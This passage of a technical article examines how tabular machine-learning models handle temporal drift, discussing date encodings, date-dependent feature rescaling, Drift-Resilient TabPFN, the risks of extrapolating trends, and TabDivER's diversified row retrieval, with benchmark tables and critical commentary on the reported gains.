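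Cai and Ye compared this encoding with simpler ones on TabReD, using their own validation protocol throughout. The table shows the average change in performance relative to leaving out the date.

| Form of the date | MLP | MLP-PLR | ModernNCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single number | −0.04% | −0.06% | −0.04% | −0.05% |
| Year, month, day, hour, minute, second | −0.70% | −0.15% | −0.32% | −0.39% |
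| General learned encoding | +0.70% | +0.01% | +0.02% | +0.25% |
| Fourier encoding | +1.31% | +0.01% | +0.30% | +0.54% |

Most of the average gain comes from the plain MLP, and most of the MLP's gain comes from one dataset, Sberbank Housing. The MLP's RMSE there fell by 8%, from 0.264 to 0.243, while its average gain on the other seven datasets was about 0.3%. A linear model without the date had an RMSE of 0.2435 on Sberbank Housing, so the encoding mainly brought a weak network to about the accuracy of a linear model.

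The yearly waves also need several years of data to be useful, since a single year cannot separate a season from a trend.

### Rescaling features by date

In a later paper, Cai and Ye use the date to change how the model reads each feature. The aim is to handle cases like the salary that no longer counts as high. A small network takes the Fourier encoding of the date and calculates three numbers for each feature x: a scale γ, an offset β and a shape λ. The model then receives

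γ × YJ(x; λ) + β

in place of x. YJ is the Yeo–Johnson transformation, which for positive x is

((x + 1)^λ − 1) / λ

The transform leaves x unchanged when λ = 1. With λ = 0.5, it turns 3 into 2 and 8 into 4, so it shortens a long tail of high values.

If all incomes rise by 20%, a scale of 1/1.2 turns a new income of $60,000 into $50,000, and the rest of the model can treat the applicant like someone who earned $50,000 before the rise. This is right if default depends on relative income or if prices have risen equally, but wrong if the applicants really are better off.

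In the published formula, the three numbers depend only on the date, so their values for a future year are forecasts. If incomes stop rising, the model may keep scaling them down. A lender could instead divide each income by the average income on its current applications, which it can calculate without waiting for outcomes.

The method improved the plain MLP by an average of 2.09% on TabReD. It helped on all eight datasets, although Sberbank Housing again accounts for about two thirds of the average. Rescaling only the raw features gave 1.83%, so most of the benefit does not require changes deeper in the network. This result is useful for models that encode numerical features as sines and cosines, such as MLP-PLR and TabM. An encoded feature no longer has a meaningful scale or skew to adjust, so Cai and Ye rescale the features before encoding them.

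With rescaling, TabM had the best average rank among 20 entries (3.5), ahead of CatBoost (4.4). The first three rows of the table show AUC, and the others show RMSE.

| Dataset | TabM | TabM with rescaling | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesite Insurance | 0.9640 | 0.9641 | 0.9639 |
| Ecom Offers | 0.6325 | 0.6318 | 0.6242 |
| HomeCredit Default | 0.8290 | 0.8457 | 0.8620 |
| Sberbank Housing | 0.2306 | 0.2285 | 0.2292 |
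| Cooking Time | 0.4813 | 0.4773 | 0.4792 |
| Delivery ETA | 0.5500 | 0.5491 | 0.5495 |
| Maps Routing | 0.1612 | 0.1610 | 0.1610 |
| Weather | 1.4887 | 1.4794 | 1.4654 |

Cai and Ye describe this as the first consistent win for a deep tabular method over boosted trees under temporal shift, but the deep method leads only in rank. CatBoost is well ahead on HomeCredit Default and Weather, and it is 0.1% better on average when each dataset's percentage difference is weighted equally. CatBoost also had no information about the date. TabM's largest gain was on HomeCredit Default, where it recovered only part of what it had lost when Cai and Ye changed the validation rows.

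### A foundation model trained on drifting tables

Ordinary tabular foundation models are vulnerable to shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found that XGBoost did better than TabPFN v2 on nine shifted datasets, and the gap was wider under concept shift than under covariate shift. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), every foundation model tested did worse on shifted data, by 0.003 to 0.060. Those shifts were between groups and places, not between years.

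Helli and colleagues tried to train a foundation model to handle drift by changing the artificial tables used to pretrain it. The original TabPFN learned from tables generated by random causal models. In each causal model, every variable is a weighted sum of its causes, passed through a simple function, plus noise. The generator picks some variables as features and another as the target, then draws rows.

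The generator for Drift-Resilient TabPFN changes the weights of a few causal links over time. It creates a second random causal model, which takes the time period as input and returns the change in each selected weight. Because one model produces all the changes, they are often correlated, as when a rise in interest rates affects several kinds of borrower at once. The table may have covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture, depending on which links change.

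The network was pretrained on about 30 million artificial tables. For each table, it received the earlier rows with their outcomes and periods, and predicted outcomes in held-out rows, including those from later periods. A user then gives it a real table with dates, along with the new rows, and it returns predictions in a single pass.

Suppose the target is a weight times x, and the weight was 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in three successive years. For x = 10 in the fourth year, a model fitted to all three years predicts about 12, and one fitted to only the latest year predicts 14. A network trained on many such steady changes can predict 16.

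Helli and colleagues tested it on 18 datasets, eight artificial and ten real. Overall, its accuracy in later periods was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest baseline, and its AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.786. But the results differed greatly between artificial and real data.

| Measure in later periods | Artificial, best baseline | Artificial, drift-resilient | Real, best baseline | Real, drift-resilient |
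|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

Almost all of the improvement in AUC comes from the artificial data. On the real data, the difference of 0.002 is much smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.01. The strongest baseline on the real data, the original TabPFN, was already ahead of CatBoost (0.796), so little of Drift-Resilient TabPFN's lead over boosted trees comes from handling drift. Its better accuracy and calibration are more encouraging, because they suggest that it adjusted the level of its probabilities even where it could not improve the ranking.

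The baselines show a similar contrast between the artificial and real data. Helli and colleagues trained CatBoost with the period as a feature, without it, and on the latest period alone. On the artificial data, the model without the period had an AUC of 0.613. Adding the period raised this to 0.730, and training on the latest period alone raised it to 0.684. On the real data, adding the period raised the AUC only from 0.794 to 0.796, and training on the latest period alone lowered it to 0.752.

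The real datasets were small, and the researchers had to sample some larger ones because the network's computation grows with the square of the number of rows. The tests therefore provide little evidence about tables with hundreds of thousands of rows, where a company would have enough recent data to refit an ordinary model. Each dataset also had only three random split dates.

### When extrapolating a trend fails

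Suppose a default rate changes by δ percentage points a year on average, and the individual yearly changes vary independently around δ with standard deviation s. The lender knows the current rate and wants to predict the rate in h years. It can assume no further change, or it can extend the average of the last m yearly changes. The expected squared errors are:

no change: h²δ² + hs²

extended trend: h²s²/m + hs²

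Extending the trend is better than assuming no change only if δ is larger than s/√m. With δ = 0.5, s = 1 and a forecast two years ahead, assuming no change gives an expected squared error of 3. Extending the latest change alone gives 6, and extending the average of nine changes gives 2.4. Even though the trend is real, the lender needs more than four past changes before extrapolation lowers the expected error. The error added by a badly estimated trend grows with the square of the horizon, so extrapolation is riskier when outcomes arrive late.

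A long, steady trend, such as the fall in deaths after heart surgery in Britain, is a good candidate for extrapolation. Extrapolation does not protect against a break such as the end of Medicare payments for inpatient consultations, because the earlier records contain no sign of it. If a trend stops or reverses, extrapolation can even make predictions worse than those of an unchanged model, because it moves the model away from the truth.

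Artificial test data tend to favor extrapolation because they change according to a regular rule. In one of Helli and colleagues' examples, clusters of points move along smooth paths, and the network correctly shifts the boundary between classes in three future periods. Its predictions also become less confident the further ahead they are. This is sensible for real data, where a wrong forecast made with a probability of 60% does less damage than one made with a probability of 95%.

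### Similar rows that are out of date

Models that look up past rows also face retrieval drift, in which a close match has an outdated outcome. *TabDivER* tries to reduce this risk by choosing a more varied set of rows for a foundation model. For each new row, it first finds a large pool of similar ones. It then selects rows one at a time, each time taking the row with the highest value of

λ × similarity − (1 − λ) × redundancy

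Similarity measures how closely a candidate row resembles the new row. Redundancy is high if the candidate resembles a row already selected or lies in a crowded part of the table. With λ = 0.5, a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 and a redundancy of 0.95 scores −0.025, so it ranks below one with a similarity of 0.8 and a redundancy of 0.6, which scores 0.1. The method adjusts λ for each new row.

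The table shows average results on six TabReD datasets with time-based splits. It omits the other two because they have too many features for some of the models. TabDPT is a foundation model that normally uses the nearest rows. TabICL does not handle regression.

| Model | AUC alone | AUC with TabDivER | RMSE alone | RMSE with TabDivER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.692 | 0.685 |
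| TabDPT | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.681 | 0.675 |
| TabICL | 0.919 | 0.916 | – | – |
| LimiX | 0.922 | 0.916 | 0.663 | 0.667 |

Variety helped TabDPT and TabPFN-v2 but slightly harmed TabICL and LimiX. The paper's explanation is that TabDPT often retrieves outdated rows, whereas TabICL's large random sample is already varied.

These differences are small, and the average AUCs cover only the two of the six datasets that are classification tasks. XGBoost has an average AUC of 0.909 in this study but only 0.77 on the same two datasets in TabReD's original results, so the figures are useful only for comparisons within the study.

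The selection rule also does not depend on when a row was recorded. Ten varied borrowers from 2019 can be just as misleading about 2024 as ten nearly identical ones. Penalizing older rows would address the problem more directly, but it could discard some that are still accurate.
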